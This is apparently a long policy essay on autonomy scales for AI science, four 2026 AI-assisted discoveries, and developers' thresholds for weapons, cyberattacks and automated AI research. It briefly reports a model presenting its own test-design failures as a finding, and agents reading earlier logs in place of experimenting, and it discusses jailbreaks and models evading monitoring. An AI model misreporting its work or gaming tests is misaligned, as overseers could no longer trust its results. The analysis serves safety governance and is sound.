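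| 2 | Joins several tasks, but people repeatedly select, approve or pass on information | Completes one bounded stage of research alone | Robots do several steps in a row, and people set up and supervise |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Links several stages, from idea to report | Robots run whole experiments, and people step in when something unexpected happens |
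| 4 | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses and reports conclusions, within a broad field that people define | Uses its results to decide the next step | Robots set up equipment and deal with unusual conditions themselves |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods, with no human part in the discovery | No such level | Robots and AI run everything, including maintenance and safety |

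The same level number means different things on different scales. The AI Scientist is a 2024 program that proposes machine learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* rates it level 4, the survey's highest level, because its results feed into its next step. King judges its insights largely incremental and closely tied to the code it started from, so it would probably reach level 3 at most on King's scale. Readers therefore learn very little when a company announces "the highest level of autonomy" without naming the scale.

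*Autonomous Research Agents* also marks the levels that a system's authors claimed without an outside check. Other scales could usefully copy this.

King insists that autonomy is separate from capability, generality, reliability and significance. A system at level 5 can therefore turn out work that is wrong or unimportant, and one at level 3 can find something that matters. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) combines autonomy and research ability in one five-level scale, from "tool-assisted" to "pioneer". A pioneer must both work without people and surpass them at research. A system that works alone but does poor research has no obvious place on that scale.

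Several other surveys distinguish an assistant from a scientist by who chooses the question. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) places an "automated research assistant" at level 2. It starts from a person's hypothesis, completes stages that people have defined, and then hands control back. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) uses a simpler scale, in which a tool does defined tasks under direct supervision, an analyst works within limits that people set, and a scientist proposes hypotheses and new lines of inquiry. The top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematics and machine learning, is a "research associate" that may run experiments for days, but the human researcher still provides the question and outlines the plan.

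A higher level of autonomy is not always better for users. Hung, Yager and colleagues surveyed 102 people about automation in materials science before proposing their own levels of laboratory autonomy, and some respondents gave examples where they preferred partial automation to a fully self-driving laboratory. Under a separate proposal described in Lab Manager, researchers would report seven measures for self-driving laboratories, including degree of autonomy and how long the system can keep operating.

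### Four results of 2026

Google DeepMind's scale is the easiest to apply to individual discoveries. Feng and colleagues left the upper rows empty in the spring of 2026, but by the end of the year several results seemed to belong there. The grades below are provisional.

The linear-time minimum spanning tree algorithm rates A3. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. As Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. The work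 was divided much as it was for the eigenweights paper, so the result gets an A. The 3 is less certain. The result settles a central question about a basic problem, but a randomized algorithm had matched its speed since the 1990s, so the practical gain may be small. Computer scientists also publish much of their best work at conferences, so the five mathematics journals are only a rough guide.

The Cohen–Lenstra result is C2, and possibly higher on both scales. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how far certain number systems depart from unique factorization into primes. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents proved one case under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that the main theorems were checked by computer. Pagano is also a co-author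 of the grading scheme. The letter grade is C if Pagano chose the strategy or helped the agents out of a dead end, and A if Pagano only stated the problem and told them to keep going. A proof of one case is certainly publishable, which makes it a 2, and it would be a 3 if specialists thought it worthy of a top journal.

Claude's invariant subspace counterexample is at least A3. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space into itself. Anthropic's five-page paper proves that the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

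Claude's signature on the paper does not affect the grade, which depends on who did the mathematics. The human authors in Feng and colleagues' project did not list AI as an author on their papers because they held that authors are accountable for a paper's contents and only people can bear that responsibility. The paper could reach Level 4, but that level requires influence on a generation of mathematicians, and Anthropic posted the paper only on 2 December.

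The attack on HAWK is C2 and fits the scale worst. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key of 128-bit strength, that would cut an attacker's work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). C is the cautious grade because a researcher was involved. The attack is clearly publishable as mathematics, but a scale based on journals doesn't measure the value of removing a flawed candidate before anyone deployed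 it.

In all four cases, people had already posed the problem, or at least put the target forward for attack. The results are strong evidence that AI can have the key idea, but no evidence that it can find a question worth asking, which King requires at level 5. The four successes also can't establish a success rate, because the list doesn't include failures.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

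GPT-6.2 Astra, which produced the ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, did much worse when Epoch AI gave it ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own originality.

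*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round of the same tests. The top-scoring work met 65 percent of the items on a marking sheet, but Epoch would still have rejected it or sent it back. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

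The contrast with the four discoveries is partly due to selection, because people announce successes, while Epoch counted every task. The tasks also differ in kind. A mathematical conjecture is stated exactly, and a computer can often check a proof of it, whereas in Epoch's work the model had to decide what a good result would look like. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes a "capability-reliability gap" between what AI systems can propose and what people can trust, and argues that this gap now limits autonomous science more than raw ability does.

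How people run the models may partly explain the reliance on first attempts. Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of one agent on the same problem often level off at very different scores, and that much more computing time does not close the gap. Each run seems to settle into a small region of possible solutions, which Papailiopoulos calls an idea basin. To counter this, the software periodically splits the agent into parallel copies that keep its files but start a fresh conversation, then continues from whichever copy scores best. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this method beat a single run by 66 percent and the best of several independent runs by 44 percent, for the same amount of computing.

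A model that appears to lack ideas may be stuck on an early idea, so graders should say how they ran it. But the method needs a score to choose between the copies, and much of Epoch's work has no automatic score.

Choosing research questions seems to be a separate weakness. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The comparison covers only one field and one scholar's work, and Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses which contend that AI's judgement about experiments already exceeds a baseline set by human experts. Still, the result is consistent with the four discoveries, where people had supplied the questions.

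### Hassabis's 1911 test

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a test that could define the top level of a scale for scientific ability. Testers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026). Hassabis said a system that could do this would be AGI.

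The test targets an ability that proofs may not reveal. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, divides discovery into three kinds of reasoning: finding patterns in data, deducing consequences, and proposing a new explanation. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered the first and are quickly mastering the second, but lack a mechanism for the third. Zahavy's main example is general relativity, because Einstein had little data to find patterns in. The mathematical results of late 2026 are deductions from accepted axioms, so they do not refute this argument. But they do weaken the idea that deduction is uninventive, because building a counterexample requires first thinking of an object that nobody has described.

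The proposal has several problems as a practical test, starting with the cutoff date. By 1911 Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and had predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces that general relativity uses. A system trained on all this would start with a good part of the key idea. A 1906 cutoff would make the test much harder, and there is no principled way to choose the year.

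Training data is another difficulty. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail only because it was trained on too little text. Adding modern text could give away the answer, even if it is only a later editor's footnote.

ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has built simulated worlds whose rules an agent must discover by experiment. Because the worlds are invented, a model cannot recall their rules from its training data. In early runs, however, agents sometimes tried to read logs of earlier attempts, when these were visible, instead of experimenting for themselves. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology. This gives a model fewer cues to recall the solution, though it may still recognize a famous problem.

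Testers would also have to decide how to word the question. If they ask for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, they have already chosen the problem, which was part of Einstein's achievement. If they ask only for something important about physics, the system might produce a good theory of something else and still fail the test. They would need a rule for grading a theory that makes the same predictions as Einstein's with different mathematics. One partial solution is to grade the predictions. Astronomers knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and a correct theory should account for the difference.

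Even a clear pass would be hard to interpret, because one success in ten thousand runs would mean something different from one in two, especially if a person had to pick out the good answer. A failure would mean little, because almost every working physicist would fail too. The test therefore works better as the highest level on a capability scale than as a definition of AGI.

A more useful version would test many smaller discoveries that a model has not seen. Epoch AI has begun to do this for machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models must invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that was not in their training data. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the improvement the human researchers had found.

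## Writing thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

A test of inventive ability cannot by itself tell a developer when a model has become dangerous. The developer also has to decide who might misuse the model, what they would do with it and how much harm they could cause. A complete threshold for misuse has five parts:

1. the actor, meaning the person or group the model would help;
2. the actor's resources, such as money, time, staff and equipment;
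3. the task the actor could complete with the model;
4. the baseline, which is what the actor could do without it;
5. the size of the harm that would follow.

Changing one part of a threshold can change which models cross it. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it enables a biology graduate with $50,000 to make a known weapon that could kill 1,000 people, when the same graduate would fail with only a search engine. If the developer replaces the graduate with an experienced professor, explaining basic laboratory work is no longer enough for a model to cross the threshold, because the professor doesn't need the explanation. If the developer instead replaces the search engine with last year's best AI model, a new model that is no better than last year's cannot cross the threshold, even if both are dangerous.

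### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each set two thresholds for these weapons. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, covers capabilities that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its upper threshold, Critical, covers capabilities that open unprecedented routes. Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level and, since April 2026, a lower Tracked Capability Level. Both levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together.

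| Threshold | Actor | Resources | Task | Baseline | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and use it | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages"; no figure |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top programmes | Take a new weapon from design to use without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
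| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with basic training in a relevant field | Not stated | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Tools and equipment, where the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a regulated or new biological one from start to finish | Not stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
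| Google DeepMind, critical level | Anyone with low to medium resources | Low to medium; no figure | "Reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe | No generative AI | "Severe scale"; no figure |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | The same | The same | The same | The same | "Significant but not severe"; no figure |

All of these thresholds leave something unspecified, and only Anthropic's upper one gives a figure for resources. Anyone who applies the lower thresholds has to decide whether the novice works in a university laboratory or a garage, because a model's help might be enough in the laboratory but not in the garage.

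A baseline with a fixed date keeps rivals' progress from shrinking the measured uplift, but it becomes harder to recreate each year because people in the comparison group have to give up tools they now use every day. Google DeepMind doesn't consider rival models when it decides whether a model has reached the threshold, but it does later, when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to add much risk if another public model is equally capable and less well protected.

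OpenAI's figure for harm applies to its whole framework and determines which kinds of danger the company tracks. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the task described in the threshold's definition. OpenAI could therefore set a much lower figure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, without changing the thresholds. That document counts a risk as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but its Tiers 2 and 3 for biology repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

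The three developers' thresholds also cover different weapons. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, which it treats as a subject for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It has one for chemical and biological weapons, but uses its biology tests as the indicator for both because biological weapons could do more harm. A model that was unusually good at chemistry could therefore cross the High threshold for chemical weapons without the biology tests detecting it.

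### Known weapons and new ones

The table mainly separates known weapons from new ones. The knowledge needed to make a known weapon already exists, but a beginner mostly lacks the practical skill to use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists laboratory skill as one of the main obstacles, especially the unwritten know-how that people pick up by doing the work and the ability to tell why a procedure failed. A model can remove this obstacle by acting as an expert tutor, without contributing any original ideas.

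A weapon that does not exist yet has no published procedure, so someone has to invent it. Anthropic suggests that only hundreds of people in the world have the expertise to do this. OpenAI lists creative ideas and the design of new pathogens among the obstacles to reaching its Critical threshold. A model that is a good research assistant can cross the lower threshold, but the upper one usually requires an inventor. Inventive ability in biology therefore separates the two levels of danger, though the same ability would be welcome in a model that looks for new medicines.

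A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without a new idea, by producing a known, regulated biological threat from start to finish with no human involvement. Anthropic requires more than a new idea. The team must be able to carry the work through to actual use, so even a brilliant design would not count if the team could not turn it into a working weapon.

Neither of Anthropic's thresholds covers a model that helps only experts, and only with known weapons. For example, a model might save a trained microbiologist a year of work on a known weapon but give answers too terse for a beginner to follow. The lower threshold concerns people with basic training, and the upper one concerns new weapons. OpenAI places models that lower barriers for experts in Tier 1, its lowest tier, probably because experts are few and many of them could manage without the model. That reasoning is plausible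 if the model helps one expert, but less so if it saves a year of work for every expert who wants it.

Anthropic has changed its view of who the upper threshold should cover. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The current version covers teams that real attackers could plausibly assemble. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

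Replacement is easier to recognize than "substantial" help, because an evaluator can ask whether the team would still need the specialist. But the new threshold leaves out help that falls short of replacement. A model would not cross it just by letting a specialist do three years' work in one, even though a state programme that already employed such specialists could benefit a good deal from that speedup.

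Google DeepMind divides its two levels by the size of the harm instead of by novelty. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the tracked level because it makes the company act before a risk becomes severe. It also points out that the two levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework never explains how they differ in practice. The distinction matters because the company must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, only if a model reaches the critical level. The company also recommends a particular standard of protection for the weights at that level, but not at the tracked level.

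Both levels concern actors with low to medium resources, so a model that helped only a rich team of experts invent something new might reach neither, depending on whether a few million dollars counts as medium.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for them. The definitions use three technical terms. A hardened system has extra protections against attack. An exploit is a working method of breaking in through a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists.

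| Threshold | Actor | Resources | Task | Baseline | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Not stated | Remove the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Existing bottlenecks | OpenAI's general figure for severe harm |
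| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, beyond someone to set a goal | Software tools for the model | Build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | Not stated | Possible catastrophe caused by a single actor |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Not stated | Not stated | Help with "high impact cyber attacks" | No generative AI | "Severe scale"; no figure |

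The thresholds for cyberattacks also separate the known from the new. A model at the High level increases the volume of attacks that already happen, while one at the Critical level can find and use unknown flaws or devise new kinds of attack. OpenAI considers these new attacks generally the most serious because defenders cannot predict them and they have so far been rare.

A weapon has to be made physically, so a weapons threshold has to describe the people who would make it, unless the model controls laboratory equipment. But a model can carry out a cyberattack itself, through a computer, and OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds mostly describe what the model can do, with little about who would use it. The exception is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where OpenAI adds that Tier 2, its equivalent of High, concerns substantial help to "small organizations". That addition could matter because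 a model that removed a bottleneck only for large criminal groups or governments would fit the High definition but arguably not Tier 2.

Thresholds of this kind are easier to test directly, because testers can let the model attack real software in a closed laboratory. They also cover cases where a model causes harm without anyone misusing it. OpenAI warns that it might be unable to track any of the other risks if a model could act independently for long periods and get past the company's restrictions and monitoring.

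Google DeepMind's cyber level still depends on expected harm, so a model could reach it or fall back below it without changing. For example, if software companies began using AI to fix flaws within hours of discovery, the expected harm from the same model would drop. OpenAI's definition of Critical would be less sensitive to this, although faster fixes would eventually change which systems count as hardened.

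OpenAI's definitions may soon change. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect what future models can do.

### Three hard cases

**"Many hardened systems"** In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company's experts had watched Astra break into one hardened browser and one hardened operating system on its own. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra could also exploit real phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

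Whether this amounts to "many hardened systems" depends on how one counts systems and what qualifies as hardened. The company's own two targets are only two products, but a popular browser runs on an enormous number of machines. A mainstream browser is also much better protected than most software, though evidently less so than the hardest targets in Irregular's tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a plain-language summary that is slightly easier to satisfy than the formal definition. It replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which allows some human involvement, and drops the requirement that the systems be critical. A strict reader of the formal definition could have concluded that Astra did not meet it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though the definition did not require it to.

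Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons uses the phrase **"significantly help."** Suppose one model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and another raises a trained person's chance from 20 percent to 30 percent. The first model multiplies the chance by ten but adds only 0.09 percentage points, while the second multiplies it by 1.5 and adds 10 points. Either could count as significant help, depending on whether "significantly" refers to the relative or the absolute increase.

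The number of people who try also matters. If 1,000 novices use the first model, it adds 0.9 successful attacks on average, while the second adds 0.1 for each trained person who uses it. One option is to require a minimum final chance of success, which Karnofsky suggested setting at 10 percent. The first model would not meet this threshold, even though it would do more harm than the second if enough novices used it.

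**"Severe scale."** An attack that killed 400 people would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but would easily qualify under its Frontier Governance Framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind would call it significant or severe.

Google DeepMind's full phrase, "additional expected harm at severe scale", is ambiguous in another way. Suppose a model adds a 1 percent chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, so the expected harm is 100 deaths. The phrase could mean that the expected harm must itself be severe, in which case 100 deaths may not be enough, or that the model must make severe events more likely, which this one clearly does. The second reading fits the framework's purpose better, because the first would exclude many unlikely catastrophes.

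### Many novices or a few expert teams

The earlier formula for expected harm, attempts × chance of success × damage, also shows why it matters whom a model helps. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that each actor makes one attempt a year and that the developer has not yet added safeguards.

| | Many novices, known weapon | A few expert teams, new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Actors who try each year | 500 | 5 |
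| Deaths from one success | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of success with the model | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected deaths a year without the model | 50 | 50 |
| Expected deaths a year with the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year added by the model | 950 | 950 |

With the model, the figure for novices is 500 × 1/500 × 1,000 = 1,000, and the figure for expert teams is 5 × 1/50,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000. The model adds the same expected harm in both cases, but the novices carry out about one successful attack a year, while the teams succeed about once in 10,000 years and kill 10 million people when they do.

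If the developer adds a filter that prevents 95 percent of the novices from getting useful help, the added harm falls from 950 expected deaths a year to about 48. Although imperfect, the filter removes most of the risk because the risk is spread over hundreds of people, most of whom give up or fail.

The same filter is less effective against the expert teams, who have the staff and money to spend months looking for a way around it. If one of the five teams succeeds, the model still adds 190 expected deaths a year. A team might also steal the weights and run the model without the filter, which very few novices could do.

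Anthropic reasons similarly. For its lower threshold, it sees the main danger as large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thinks this is more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's restrictions on a wide range of requests, than through theft of the model. Its priority is therefore to find and block such jailbreaks quickly.

For the upper threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models strongly enough that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to bypass the restrictions reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It expects this to require security of roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Its own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and advise governments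 on detecting them early. The wider restrictions will probably also block more legitimate scientists, since designing new biological agents is useful in medicine.

Google DeepMind's choice of actor leads it to a different security standard. For its critical CBRN level, it recommends "Security level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. It acknowledges that stolen weights could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but argues that the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. That argument holds for the novices in the example but not for the expert teams. A thief could also publish the weights, which would give the novices a model without restrictions.

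The baseline affects this estimate too. If rival models already let novices succeed 1 time in 1,000, a developer that used those models as its baseline would count 500 added deaths instead of 950.

Real estimates would be far less certain than these invented figures. The result for the expert teams depends entirely on the difference between a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 and one of 1 in 50,000, and no experiment could detect that difference. The calculation helps in choosing safeguards because it shows which quantity each one reduces, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

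### Whether anyone can measure these words

One objection to all these thresholds is that nobody can measure "significant" or "severe", so a company can decide what the words mean after seeing the test results. The problem is more awkward for OpenAI because its own rules allow thresholds only for measurable dangers, meaning those where tests can closely track the potential for severe harm.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still young.

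Anthropic replies that exact tests written in advance would be worse. It stopped using them in October 2024, explaining that they might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold required, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic now wants developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, and ideally wants outside bodies to judge whether the argument is good enough. Until such bodies exist, the company that wrote the threshold usually also decides whether its own model has crossed it.

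OpenAI attaches numbers to its tests rather than its definitions. For each biology test it sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level in question. It chose the scores for three of its newest tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult. The scores are precise, but they measure performance on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. OpenAI still makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

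These replies justify leaving the tests open but not leaving the words undefined. Google DeepMind could say how many deaths make a harm severe without knowing anything about future tests. OpenAI has given a figure, and Anthropic has given a comparison with COVID-19 for new weapons. Developers could also give figures for the actor's money and time, and say whether "significantly" refers to the increase in the chance of success or to the resulting chance.

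A fuller version of the lower threshold might specify a person with a science degree, $50,000 and one year. A model would meet the threshold if it raised that person's chance of making a known weapon able to kill 1,000 people from almost nothing with the tools of 2021 to at least 5 percent. These figures are as arbitrary as the earlier ones, and no one could measure that chance directly. But evaluators who disagreed about a model would at least be judging it against the same person, weapon and probability.

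## Writing thresholds for automated AI research

Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe harm that someone could do with a model. Developers have set separate thresholds for automated AI research because it could bring all the other dangerous capabilities sooner, even though it may harm nobody directly. Anthropic argues that this automation could speed up progress so much that every other threat in its policy would develop very quickly.

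The pace of AI progress matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a developer expects that in 18 months it will have a model that could help a novice make a known weapon, and it needs 12 months to prepare the safeguards. If automated research doubles the pace of progress, the developer will have the model in nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready.

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope this will also bring a breakthrough in alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions and values. If it did, AI in the example would also help finish the protections early. Many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up, and fear an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly surpass human abilities.

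The five-part description of a misuse threshold fits automated AI research badly. The actor is the developer's own research department, its resources are the company's computers, and the harm depends on what later models can do. Until April 2025, OpenAI treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. It then gave self-improvement separate thresholds because a rapid acceleration in AI development would be hard to track and might cause irreversible harm.

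### The definitions side by side

| Threshold | What meets it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (either one is enough) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Not stated |
| | A new generation of model in one fifth of the time, kept up for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
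| Anthropic (either one is enough) | Models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Its own staff |
| | Progress at double the rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and likely to accelerate further | Both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate observed without it |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster | Historical rates |
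| Google DeepMind, automation level | The model can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", at roughly the same cost | Those teams |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | The company cannot rule out that the model, without further safeguards, would significantly undermine human control | Basic oversight |

Some of these definitions concern what a model could do, and others concern how fast AI is progressing. A developer can test for an ability before using a model, whereas a change of pace usually becomes clear only in hindsight. But measuring pace can detect faster progress that a test of ability misses. If models did 95 percent of a company's research and people did the rest, the models could not replace the staff, yet progress might already be several times faster.

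Google DeepMind treats accelerating AI research and automating it as separate levels, and recommends stronger protection of the model weights for automation. It expects acceleration to come from models working inside a company's research tools and routines, so a thief would gain less from the weights alone. Anyone with a model that could fully automate research and enough computing power to run it might quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities.

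Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on how much the definition allows it to cost. Suppose a research staff costs $1 billion a year and a model could do all its work for $3 billion. The model would meet Anthropic's definition, which would allow up to $5 billion, but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's higher allowance makes sense as an early warning, because prices for a given level of AI ability have been falling quickly.

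The phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model can replace at least one team, perhaps a small one doing routine work, or that it can replace whichever team somebody picks. The second reading is more natural and much harder to satisfy. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by specifying its "entire set" of researchers.

OpenAI's High threshold is based on a model's effect on a whole department, so whether a model meets it depends partly on how people use the model. The same model could meet the threshold at a company whose researchers rely on it all day but not at one where they rarely use it.

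Developers can use their own progress as evidence of how much a model speeds up AI research, an advantage they lack with weapons. Google DeepMind can rely on this evidence because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up that research. When it tests for misuse, it has to allow for outsiders who might put more effort than its own testers into getting dangerous help from a model.

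In principle, Anthropic's threshold also covers automated research in other fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits current models' strengths and is easier to measure.

### What doubling the rate means

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two normal years of progress in one year. In its example, a developer in a normal year uses 3 times as much computation as the year before and gets 3 times as much out of each unit through better algorithms, for a 9-fold "effective scale-up". Each year's gain multiplies the last, so two normal years bring a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. A developer working at double the rate would therefore achieve about an 81-fold scale-up in one year.

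In general, if a normal year brings a scale-up of g, a year at r times the normal rate brings g^r:

| Rate of progress | Effective scale-up in one year |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9 |
| 1.5 times | 27 |
| 2 times (Anthropic's threshold) | 81 |
| 5 times (the multiple in OpenAI's Critical threshold) | 59,049 |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because OpenAI's baseline is the time it took to produce a generation of models in 2024. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as the accelerated time, which implies a normal time of about 20 weeks.

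Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. By its figures, if twice the productivity makes algorithms improve twice as fast, they improve 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year. The company still has only 3 times as much computation, because better researchers don't produce more chips. Total progress is then 27-fold in a year, which is 1.5 times the normal rate. Doubling the rate would require 81-fold progress. To reach that through faster algorithmic progress alone, the company would need to improve its algorithms 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years.

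Even that example is generous, because it assumes that researchers who work twice as fast make discoveries twice as fast. In practice, they spend much of their time waiting. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of which the team spends waiting for experiments to finish on scarce computers. If AI makes the team four times faster at everything else, the other five weeks shrink to 1.25, and the whole project takes 6.25 weeks, which is only 1.6 times faster.

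### Anthropic's rewordings of 2026

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since rewriting its policy in February 2026. On 2 April it changed the criteria for deciding when a model has reached the threshold. It described that day's policy changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that some changes to the threshold were substantive and said they brought the wording closer to what it had intended.

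The 8 July revision addressed what to do if AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose good ideas become harder to find, so that a year without AI would bring only a 3-fold scale-up, but AI tools restore the usual 9-fold. A 9-fold scale-up equals two successive 3-fold ones, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than in the past.

Anthropic decided that this case should not count. If the slowdown keeps offsetting the help from AI, there is a strong argument for expecting steady progress instead of acceleration. Under the current wording, progress must be at least double both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect without that help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.

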